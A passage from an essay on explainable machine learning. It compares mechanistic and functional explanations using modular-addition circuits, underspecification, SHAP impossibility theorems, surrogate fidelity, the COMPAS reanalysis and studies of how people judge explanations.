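where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell the methods apart. Someone who also sees the scores can, because the Pizza's extra factor shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the supposed Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Whether two networks compute the same function therefore depends on what counts as an output.

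More recent work disputes the Clock part of this account. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons of the same two trained networks in groups. In both networks, the first layer after the attention step arranged the pairs of numbers in the disc that averaging produces. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both kinds of network use one abstract procedure, though the details differ.

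This dispute is about what these networks learned and how much detail to describe it in. It doesn't affect the logical point, which anyone can confirm by writing two programs for the lender's rule. One checks for a high income and then for a clean record. The other gives a point for each and approves anyone with two points. Both make the same decision about every applicant.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

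He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two systems that one input–output experiment cannot tell apart. Each has four noisy units that are either on or off. In one system the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a one-way chain. If an experimenter sets the input unit and reads the output unit two steps later, both systems give every result with exactly the same probability, so no number of trials would show which system she has. If she also records one inner unit, the odds in favour of the right system reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The match holds only at that delay, so a different experiment could distinguish the systems.

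In another experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether the number of 1s in a six-digit binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the answer, they replaced some units' activity with the same units' activity from a run on another sequence, then checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. They looked for the smallest set of units for which it did so more than 90% of the time. That set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

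Larger models differed too. Three language models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads, the components that move information between words, to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and two networks could follow the same procedure while spreading the work over different numbers of parts. So the results show that models with nearly the same accuracy can have different circuits, but not that circuits of different sizes implement different algorithms. Looking inside a model leaves some ambiguity as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

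### Inputs that nobody tried

A loan model with 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible applications, or about 1.07 billion. Testing 10,000 different ones covers

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00093\%$$

of them. Suppose the model follows a simple rule everywhere except on one application, which it wrongly refuses. A random sample of 10,000 has about one chance in 107,000 of including that application.

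Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't solve the problem, because without further assumptions the exception could be any untested application. Similarly, it is easier to prove that the model uses a particular feature than that it doesn't. If two applications differ only in the landline entry and receive different decisions, the model must use that entry. Proving that it never does would require testing a pair for every combination of the other 29 features, about 537 million pairs.

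One exception in a billion is harmless if no such applicant turns up. If 10,000 randomly chosen applicants include no exception, the tester can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the population she sampled.

But suppose one applicant in 100,000 holds a certain kind of work permit, and the model gets all of these applicants wrong. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The lender then opens an office in a city where one applicant in ten holds this permit. The model hasn't changed, but it now gets at least a tenth of that office's decisions wrong.

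### Models that score alike and behave differently

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the process then favours the model that will also do well on data from other sources.

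Suppose a hospital trains the same network twice on the same X-rays, changing only its random starting parameters. Both versions correctly classify 95% of held-out images. In these images, diseased lungs show a shadow and a slight brightness that the hospital's scanner adds around it. One version relies mainly on the shadow and the other on the brightness. When the hospital buys a new scanner, accuracy stays at 95% for the version that uses the shadow but might fall to 70% for the other.

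D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns a misleading shortcut because it improves accuracy on the training data. In one example they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious marks. The ink also helped on held-out images, so any model trained for accuracy on such images would tend to use it. Identically trained models should then fail in the same way, whereas with underspecification they fail in different ways or to different degrees.

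D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, and gave them stress tests. Some compared accuracy across subgroups, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and others altered individual inputs to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. Models with nearly equal scores on held-out data behaved differently on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

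Those models date from 2020 or earlier, but the pattern has appeared since. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks matched on standard measures of the information in their internal activity but differed in their circuits and in how well they classified images unlike their training data. This supports Páez's premise that a good record isn't enough for trust. But D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their models by observing outputs, so their evidence doesn't show that finding such differences requires understanding the mechanism.

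### What feature scores can't settle

A refused applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing when the scoring method is both complete and linear. A *complete* method's scores add up to the gap between this output and the average for a set of reference cases, a property also called local accuracy. A *linear* method scores each feature separately when the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

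A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the reference case is a person earning £20,000, and two models give these probabilities of approval:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| £45,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| £50,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £55,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Completeness forces the score for income to be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in both models, even though a small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts her under model B. A third model could match model A near £50,000 but give 0.9 at £20,000, and the score would then be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because income must get the same score in a model that ignores all the others.

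The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary over a continuous range around the applicant, and some reference cases must lie outside the small neighbourhood in question. (The lender's yes-or-no features don't qualify.) Second, the model must come from a family so flexible that its behaviour in that neighbourhood says little about its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Now take any rule for deciding from the scores whether the model behaves in one specified way or another. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the model behaves in the first way, sensitivity is its chance of being right when it behaves in the second, and both refer to the worst model of each kind. Then

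$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the scores offer no guaranteed improvement on a coin toss.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about models that developers actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for one family of simple random curves, under a condition on the reference cases, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They determined the right answer by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

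The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they may seem, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people look at regions. The tabular results are harder to dismiss. People also use such scores to make real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe.

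Scoring features individually can fail even without the flexibility of neural networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features together can succeed where individual scoring fails.

### Why explanation methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

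Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. For example, suppose the black box computes *x*² for values from −1 to 1. The best straight line overall is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ at the middle and at both ends, so *d* is ½. The line that fits best very close to zero is the constant 0, which is wrong by 1 at the ends.

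The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of *d*, since every line must be wrong by at least *d* somewhere. It doesn't apply if the black box is linear, because *d* is then zero. It also doesn't show that an explanation is wrong in the neighbourhood where it was fitted. In practice, asking for the best explanation makes no sense until the user has said which changes to the input she cares about.

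Few users seem to do this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

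The interviewees cared about whether the explanation methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into measures, such as the share of the top five features that two explanations have in common. They applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed.

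They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The sample is small, and practice may have improved since the study in 2022. But the cause of conflict that Han and colleagues identified doesn't depend on the date or the model, since any two methods that explore different neighbourhoods of a curved function can give different explanations.

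Whether two explanations of a model agree doesn't establish whether either is correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. This spares users some confusion, but it changes the model and doesn't establish which explanation of the original was correct.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues found with LIME that their classifier relied on the word "Posting", which suggests that explanations can reveal faults nobody was looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works in general. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained models to rely on an irrelevant cue by adding it to the training images of one class only. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a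 blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of image models that relied on a spurious cue, such as a tag, stripes or blur, with explanations of normal models. When the researchers knew the cue and tested with images that contained it, feature attributions could reveal a tag or stripes but were less effective for blur. The attributions also wrongly highlighted the cue in models that didn't use it. When the images didn't contain the cue, as happens if a tester doesn't know to include it, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a model that relied on the cue from a normal one.

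In a further study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some knew which cues the model might be using. None of the explanations helped the others detect the fault. The only type that helped those who knew measured how strongly the model responded to a concept the tester had specified, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

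These results are compatible with the "Posting" example. The posts that Ribeiro and colleagues inspected contained the word, which was obviously unrelated to religion. An explanation can expose a cue that is present in the chosen example and that the reader recognises as irrelevant, but it helps much less if the cue is absent or hard to see.

Some of the methods in the test used the network's internal activity or parameters, so partial access to the inside didn't solve the problem either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues. But it measures only the explanations, so it doesn't show whether a person who suspects nothing would notice the cue. Someone can also deliberately deceive unsuspecting users by building a biased model that looks harmless when explained with methods such as LIME and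 SHAP, as earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues shows.

### When testing is enough

If two mechanisms give the same output for every input, the model behaves the same whichever one it contains. For example, a loan applicant gets the same decision whether the lender's program counts points or checks equivalent conditions in turn. A defender of testing can therefore argue that the only remaining concern is how the model behaves on untested inputs, and that well-chosen tests can cover the important ones.

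This is clearly right when a tester can try every input, as with the lender's eight possible applications or the 3,481 pairs of numbers in addition modulo 59.

Testing can also work for larger models if the question is specific and the output can't change too abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues considered whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. A large effect at one point then has to extend to nearby points, so random tests have a reasonable chance of finding it. By their formula, each test of a single feature has a 40% chance of revealing an existing effect, and five tests have a 92% chance. For ten features together, they calculated that about 20,000 tests give a chance of over 90%, with no false alarms.

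The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If each added feature reduces the chance of success per test by the same factor, which matches the reported figure for ten features, then 20 features would take about 200 million tests. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients under the same limit on abrupt change. In this case, querying the model many times is more reliable than computing a sophisticated score.

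Outputs alone can't establish a limit on how abruptly a model's output changes, because a narrow spike could always lie between two tested points. A developer could build the model to obey such a limit or calculate one from its parameters, but an outsider with only test results has to assume one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly proves that if the model could be any polynomial, an explanation giving its output and slope at one input can't rule out any possibility about which side of a yes-or-no decision other inputs fall on. The same explanation narrows the possibilities if the model's slopes are bounded and change smoothly.

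For a large model without such a limit, success still depends on someone thinking of the right test. Trying images from the new scanner first would expose the version of the hospital's network that relies on brightness, but the hospital would think to do this only if it suspected that the scanner matters.

Some questions are about the mechanism itself, and testing behaviour can't answer them even in principle. He et al. give the example of theories that tie consciousness to how a system is organised inside. Their two systems differ on one measure of this organisation, although their outputs match at the chosen delay.

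The mechanism can also start to affect behaviour when someone modifies the model. Zhong and colleagues simplified their two networks by keeping only the three most prominent circles in each one's representation of the numbers. Both networks had added perfectly before the change, but afterwards only the network they identified as a Clock still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. A developer comparing only the original networks' answers could not have predicted which one would start making mistakes.

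## When a simple explanation misleads

Any explanation short enough to use has to leave out something about the model. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which omits the streets and shows the stations roughly evenly spaced, whatever the real distances. For passengers who want to know where to change trains, the even spacing is an *idealisation*, a deliberate falsehood that makes something true easier to grasp.

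Whether a simplification misleads depends on what someone wants to know. A tourist in London might use the same kind of map to decide whether to walk from Leicester Square to Covent Garden. The stations are only about 300 yards apart, but the map's even spacing hides this, so she pays for a train. For her, the spacing is a *distortion*, a falsehood that changes her answer to the question she cares about.

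Leaving out detail can mislead people even when everything that remains is true. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps of one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Both may correctly mark the parts of the picture that affect the network's output, but neither shows how the network uses those parts, so they can't explain why it would assign one label rather than the other. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct label, which hides the problem.

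### A flat line that hides a rule

Suppose a bank's fraud model flags a payment when the card and the shop come from different countries. Half the cards are British and half are French, the shops are split the same way, and the card's country is independent of the shop's.

| Card | Shop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| British | Britain | allow |
| British | France | flag |
| French | Britain | flag |
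| French | France | allow |

To draw a partial dependence plot for the card, an analyst makes every card French and averages the outputs, then does the same with British cards:

$$\text{PD}(\text{French}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{PD}(\text{British}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The line for the card's country is flat, and so is the line for the shop. Both are correct, since changing the country of every card would leave the share of flagged payments at one half. But an analyst who concludes that the card's country doesn't matter is wrong about every payment, because changing that country always reverses the decision.

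Other statistics do better because they show that both features matter, but they don't show that the model compares them. Shuffling the cards makes half of the decisions wrong, so the card's permutation importance is 1/2. For a French card used in Britain, the card and the shop each get a Shapley score of 1/4. A model that adds half a point for a French card and half a point for a British shop would produce the same Shapley scores for this payment.

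The flat line also depends on the mix of payments. If 60% of the shops were in France, the plot would show a flag rate of 0.4 for French cards and 0.6 for British ones, so French cards would look safer. The reverse would be true if 60% were in Britain, even though the model would be using the same rule.

Plotting the average output for each pair of values would reveal this rule. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs of features to plot, and if a rule depends on three features in a similar way, all the plots for pairs can be flat too.

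### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If a surrogate always agrees with the black box, people can use the surrogate instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't know whether to trust a particular explanation. She concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

The lender's model uses three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible applications. A tree that uses income and past default matches the model on all eight. Even if the model were a large neural network, the lender could replace it with this tree without changing any decision. Rudin's claim about redundancy is right in this case, and the result supports her advice to use readable models from the start.

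However, an exact surrogate isn't always readable. Suppose a model says yes whenever an odd number of its 30 features are present. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a decision tree has to check all 30 every time. The complete tree has 2³⁰ leaves, more than a billion, although a person could state the rule in a sentence. Finding a readable form for an exact explanation can also be very hard. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports other researchers' proofs that producing explanations both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

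An explanation that matches every observed output can still be wrong about the model. If the lender replaced its model with the tree that uses postcode instead of income, no current applicant's decision would change, but an applicant with a high income who later moved to postcode B would lose her loan.

An explanation that covers only some cases can also be right every time without making the model redundant. "The model refuses everyone with a past default" is always true of the lender's model, but it doesn't determine the outcome for anyone else. A correct counterfactual explanation also covers only part of the model's behaviour, because it describes one change for one applicant. Rudin's dilemma applies only to explanations as she defines them, which are separate models meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.

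If a surrogate's output differs from the model's in 10% of cases, a bank can find those cases by running both on every application, and can withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. The other 90% are a harder problem, because a surrogate can give the same output as the model for a different reason, and comparing outputs won't reveal that.

Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, doesn't follow. A bad explanation gives people no additional reason to trust a model, but it doesn't make a model that has predicted thousands of outcomes correctly any less accurate.

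### Where the errors fall

A single fidelity figure can hide errors that fall mainly on the people who most need an explanation. Suppose a lender's model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 100, and a surrogate matches its decision for 950 of the 1,000.

| Model's decision | Applicants | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | 890 | 10 | 1.1% |
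| Refuse | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |

The surrogate has 95% fidelity, but it is wrong about 40% of the refused applicants. Even a rule that approves everyone would have 90% fidelity.

The surrogate predicts approval for these 40 people, so it cannot explain why the model refused them. Suppose the model refused all of them because they had recently arrived from abroad and had short credit histories. An auditor who read only the surrogate could miss this rule, even though the rule accounts for two in five refusals.

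The lender could avoid the problem by reporting fidelity separately for approvals and refusals, and for any group that might be treated differently. It would need enough cases in each group for a reliable estimate. If the 100 refusals are a random sample, the true error rate for refusals could be ten percentage points higher or lower than 40%.

### What ProPublica inferred about COMPAS

COMPAS rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so ProPublica's journalists studied the scores instead. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records.

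ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to data on 6,172 defendants. The outcome was whether a defendant got a medium or high score, meaning 5 or above. The inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported that, after adjusting for the other factors, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

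The published coefficients give that figure for one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His probability of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the probabilities are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only 26%.

ProPublica also compared the scores with whether defendants later reoffended. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. But among all defendants with such a score, the rates of reoffending were similar, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often people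 with high scores reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely she is to get a high score anyway.

These comparisons measure the score's errors directly and don't depend on how COMPAS works. The regression supports a claim about the formula only if it separates race from everything else that affects the score.

### The reanalysis

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and also found a large coefficient for race, but they disagreed with ProPublica about what it meant. To find out how COMPAS uses age, they tried to reconstruct part of its formula.

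Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. A person with no criminal history before the current arrest, and the lowest possible answers on everything else, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. So Rudin and colleagues used the lowest scores at each age to estimate the effect of age without having all the other inputs.

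According to the guide, these lowest scores should form a straight line, but they form a curve. For general reoffending, the raw score behind the 1-to-10 rating falls by 0.056 points a year until about age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The score for violent reoffending falls even more steeply among young defendants.

ProPublica's regression grouped ages into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. On the reconstructed curve for violent reoffending, the 19-year-old scores about 0.7 points higher. If black defendants under 25 were younger on average than white defendants under 25, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

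Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the COMPAS score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

A variable that improves predictions only slightly can still matter to a defendant. Including race reduced the linear model's error for general reoffending from 0.573 to 0.562. By a rough calculation, an average gap of about 0.22 points between the two racial groups would produce that reduction if the groups were equally large. For a defendant under 33, that gap is equivalent to being about four years younger on the reconstructed curve.

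Such a gap wouldn't show that the formula contains race. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or substance abuse, and some of these may correlate with race. One question, for example, is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. The score could depend heavily on answers to questions like this without using race itself.

### The replies

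Northpointe had already criticised ProPublica's regression in 2016, and ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) records that the journalists stood by their conclusions. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the regression as an attempt to find a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar defendants. Such a relationship could exist even if COMPAS doesn't use race, so this is a weaker claim than saying that it does. But the claim still depends on which defendants count as similar, so the later criticism of the age bands applies to it too.

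Northpointe's representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, also replied to the reanalysis, saying that the guide contained "a clearly informal description" of the score and that any transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description was an equation. They took the reply as a sign that they were right about the curve.

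Another of Northpointe's points exposed a weakness in the reanalysis. COMPAS counts past arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges when they found that its scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history. When they switched to arrests, the relationship was somewhat clearer. Their test of race had also used charges, so it may have adjusted poorly for criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify their reconstruction. Northpointe could settle whether the formula uses race by publishing it. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent. But showing that the formula doesn't use race wouldn't change the difference in error rates.

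### Rationales or idealised models?

Babic and colleagues made a broader objection in 2021, which Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). They argued that explanations of black boxes are after-the-fact rationales, which may not be the actual reasons for a prediction or be causally related to it. In their view, such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model.

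The criticism that explanations can confuse correlations with causes applies to some methods more than others. ProPublica had only records of past scores, so a factor that its regression linked to the scores may not have influenced them. LIME changes the input and runs the model again, so its explanations reflect how the model responds to those changes, even though the model's actual steps may be nothing like LIME's linear formula.

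Fleisher accepts that a surrogate works differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He argues that it can still provide significant understanding, because scientific models also misrepresent what they explain. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. The more complicated van der Waals equation corrects for both simplifications, but the ideal gas law still helps people understand how gases behave.

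His other example is about vampire bats, which feed blood to hungry companions. A biologist can show how this habit might evolve by modelling it as a repeated exchange of favours between two bats. In the model, the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Neither is true of bats, but these assumptions remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how returning favours benefits each animal.

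Fleisher gives three signs that a misrepresentation is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simpler, it marks factors that make no important difference, or it draws attention to the causal pattern someone wants to understand. He argues that LIME shows all three, because its linear formula is simple, it gives unimportant parts of the input a weight of zero, and it concentrates on inputs similar to the original. He adds that these signs count only if a model also succeeds in other ways, for instance by predicting well, since an obviously false model can be simple too.

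The comparison is weakest for features that LIME gives a weight of zero. Physicists have good evidence that attraction between molecules hardly affects a gas at low pressure, so they can safely ignore it there. But LIME can give a feature a weight of zero merely because the analyst asked for a short list. If a model depends equally on three features and the analyst asks for two, LIME has to leave out one that matters just as much. Fleisher says that any competent user will recognise a flagrant falsehood as a sign that something is irrelevant. But a loan applicant looking at a chart of two features can't tell that the third was left out to save space.

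Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with science, taking it as a reason to doubt that most explanation methods provide understanding. They made an exception for their own counterfactual method. One difference between the cases is how well people know an approximation's limits. Engineers know roughly when the ideal gas law stops being accurate, but someone reading a feature chart may have no idea how far the inputs can change before the chart becomes wrong.

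Páez defends surrogates on similar grounds, including extremely simple "toy" surrogates, but his defence depends on his requirement that users know where a surrogate fails. A two-question tree might give a new employee a useful first impression of a lending model, but it could seriously mislead an auditor looking for rare kinds of unfair refusal.

### Explanations used in science

Oh defends post hoc explanations for the narrower purpose of making scientific discoveries with machine learning. He distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. In his view, an approximate explanation can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge that it is approximate and test it rigorously against evidence.

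Suppose a model predicts which patients will respond to a drug, and SHAP gives a high score to a particular gene. Biologists can test whether the gene affects the response even if SHAP's explanation of the model is wrong. They will learn something about the drug if the gene does affect the response, and otherwise they will have wasted some time but needn't believe anything false about the drug.

This defence doesn't apply when someone wants to know why a model refused her a loan. She is asking about the model's decision, so evidence about whether people like her usually repay can't show that the explanation is correct. Oh limits his argument to scientific uses of accessible models and excludes proprietary ones. His argument therefore doesn't cover COMPAS, because its formula was secret and ProPublica wanted to know how the system treated people.

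### When the defence works

The ideal gas law suggests that a surrogate is a useful idealisation only if its users know where it applies. A lender could state, for example, that its surrogate covers "applicants aged 25 to 60 with at least three years of credit history". Without such a statement, an applicant outside that range may rely on an explanation that nobody has tested on anyone like her.

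Users also need to know how often and how badly a simple explanation is wrong within its intended range. Checking outputs can be easier for an analyst than for a physicist, because the analyst can run a model on thousands of invented applications in a few minutes. She should report errors separately for different groups, since an overall agreement rate of, say, 95% may hide a 40% error rate among refusals. If the explanation is meant to identify the reasons for a decision, she needs evidence that those reasons are correct as well as evidence that the outputs match.

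Finally, the falsehood mustn't affect the answer to the question the explanation is meant to address. ProPublica's age bands were accurate enough to show that young defendants tend to get higher scores than middle-aged ones. But they were a poor choice for isolating the effect of race, because race and age were correlated in the data and the bands hid differences in age. LIME's linear formula was similarly harmless for one purpose in an example Fleisher cites from Ribeiro and colleagues, where it revealed that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The developers didn't need to know exactly how much weight the classifier gave to snow to see that it was relying on the wrong thing.

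Evidence about how often practitioners meet these conditions is indirect but not encouraging. In most cases, the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, which suggests they hadn't established where each method was accurate. Molnar and colleagues also observed that many methods provide no margin of error.

Some of the conditions are sometimes met in practice. According to Fleisher, LIME warns its user when it can't find a reasonably faithful linear model. ProPublica published its data and code, which let Rudin and colleagues find the problem with the age bands. Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, and claims only that they are possible in principle.

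He also sets a stricter standard for explanations meant to justify a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, that must be the real reason. An approximation that helps the bank's engineers find faults may not be good enough for her refusal letter.

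## Whether functional explanations make people trust models too much

A refusal letter that wrongly gives low income as the reason misleads an applicant only if she believes it. Páez expects people to believe functional explanations too readily, because these suit their preferences and leave them content with a model they don't understand. Experiments can test this psychological claim.

In experiments on this question, some researchers ask people how well they understand a model, some ask how much they trust it, and some count how often they follow its wrong advice. A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. A loan officer might learn from a chart that the model relies on postcodes, feel that she understands it, and trust it less. People can also follow a model's advice while distrusting it.

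### The appeal of purposes and simple causes

Young schoolchildren tend to accept that rocks are pointy "so that animals wouldn't sit on them". Deborah Kelemen reported this in 1999, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reviews it alongside later work on adults. Adults mostly reject such explanations, but they accept more of them when they have to answer quickly, and even professional physical scientists accept some under that pressure. Kelemen concluded that people explain things by their purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency without removing it.

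People quickly reject some explanations that cite a purpose, though, such as "animals grow ears because they need to smell things". Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, propose that people judge these explanations by how well the purpose fits the thing's form. Wings suit flying, so "butterflies have wings for flying" sounds right before anyone has thought about evolution. This cue can mislead, since noses are also well suited to holding up glasses, but that isn't why we have them. In five studies with 852 participants, people relied less on mechanistic considerations when they had information about a function, and they accepted more false explanations when the fit was good.

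In the explanation "The model looks at past defaults because its job is to predict future ones," the behavior fits the purpose very well, so a listener might accept the explanation without asking whether the model uses past defaults at all. This is an extrapolation from Liquin and Lombrozo, who didn't test explanations of AI models, but it closely matches Páez's worry about purpose-based explanations.

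The preference for purposes may also be weaker than Kelemen's results suggest. In one of her questions, the alternative to a purpose was the explanation that a dinosaur had a long tail because its feathers were big and stuck out behind it. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, point out that this describes how the tail came about, not how it works. They showed 100 people short animations, such as an owl twisting its neck almost all the way round, and asked which question they would rather have answered. Most chose how the twisting works over how the neck came to exist. Another 100 people judged explanations of how things work more informative than explanations of how they arose. These results suggest that Kelemen's participants may have been choosing between a purpose and an unpopular kind of mechanism, but they don't show that people prefer mechanisms to purposes, because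 neither experiment offered a purpose as an option.

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked participants to diagnose imaginary patients whose two symptoms could come from one disease or two. Participants favoured the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to prefer two. People could favour a LIME explanation limited to two features for the same reason, even when the model uses 20. They could also favour a simplified diagram of a network's circuits, so the preference is not specific to functional explanations.

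### What people carry over to new cases

Páez relied on an experiment about how people generalize from what they know. In *Explanation and inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) told 252 online participants about invented plants, animals and objects. A narp, for example, is a plant with speckles. The gene XP2 causes the speckles, which attract the butterflies that pollinate the plant. Participants read both facts and then explained in a sentence why narps have speckles, so they could cite the gene, the butterflies or both.

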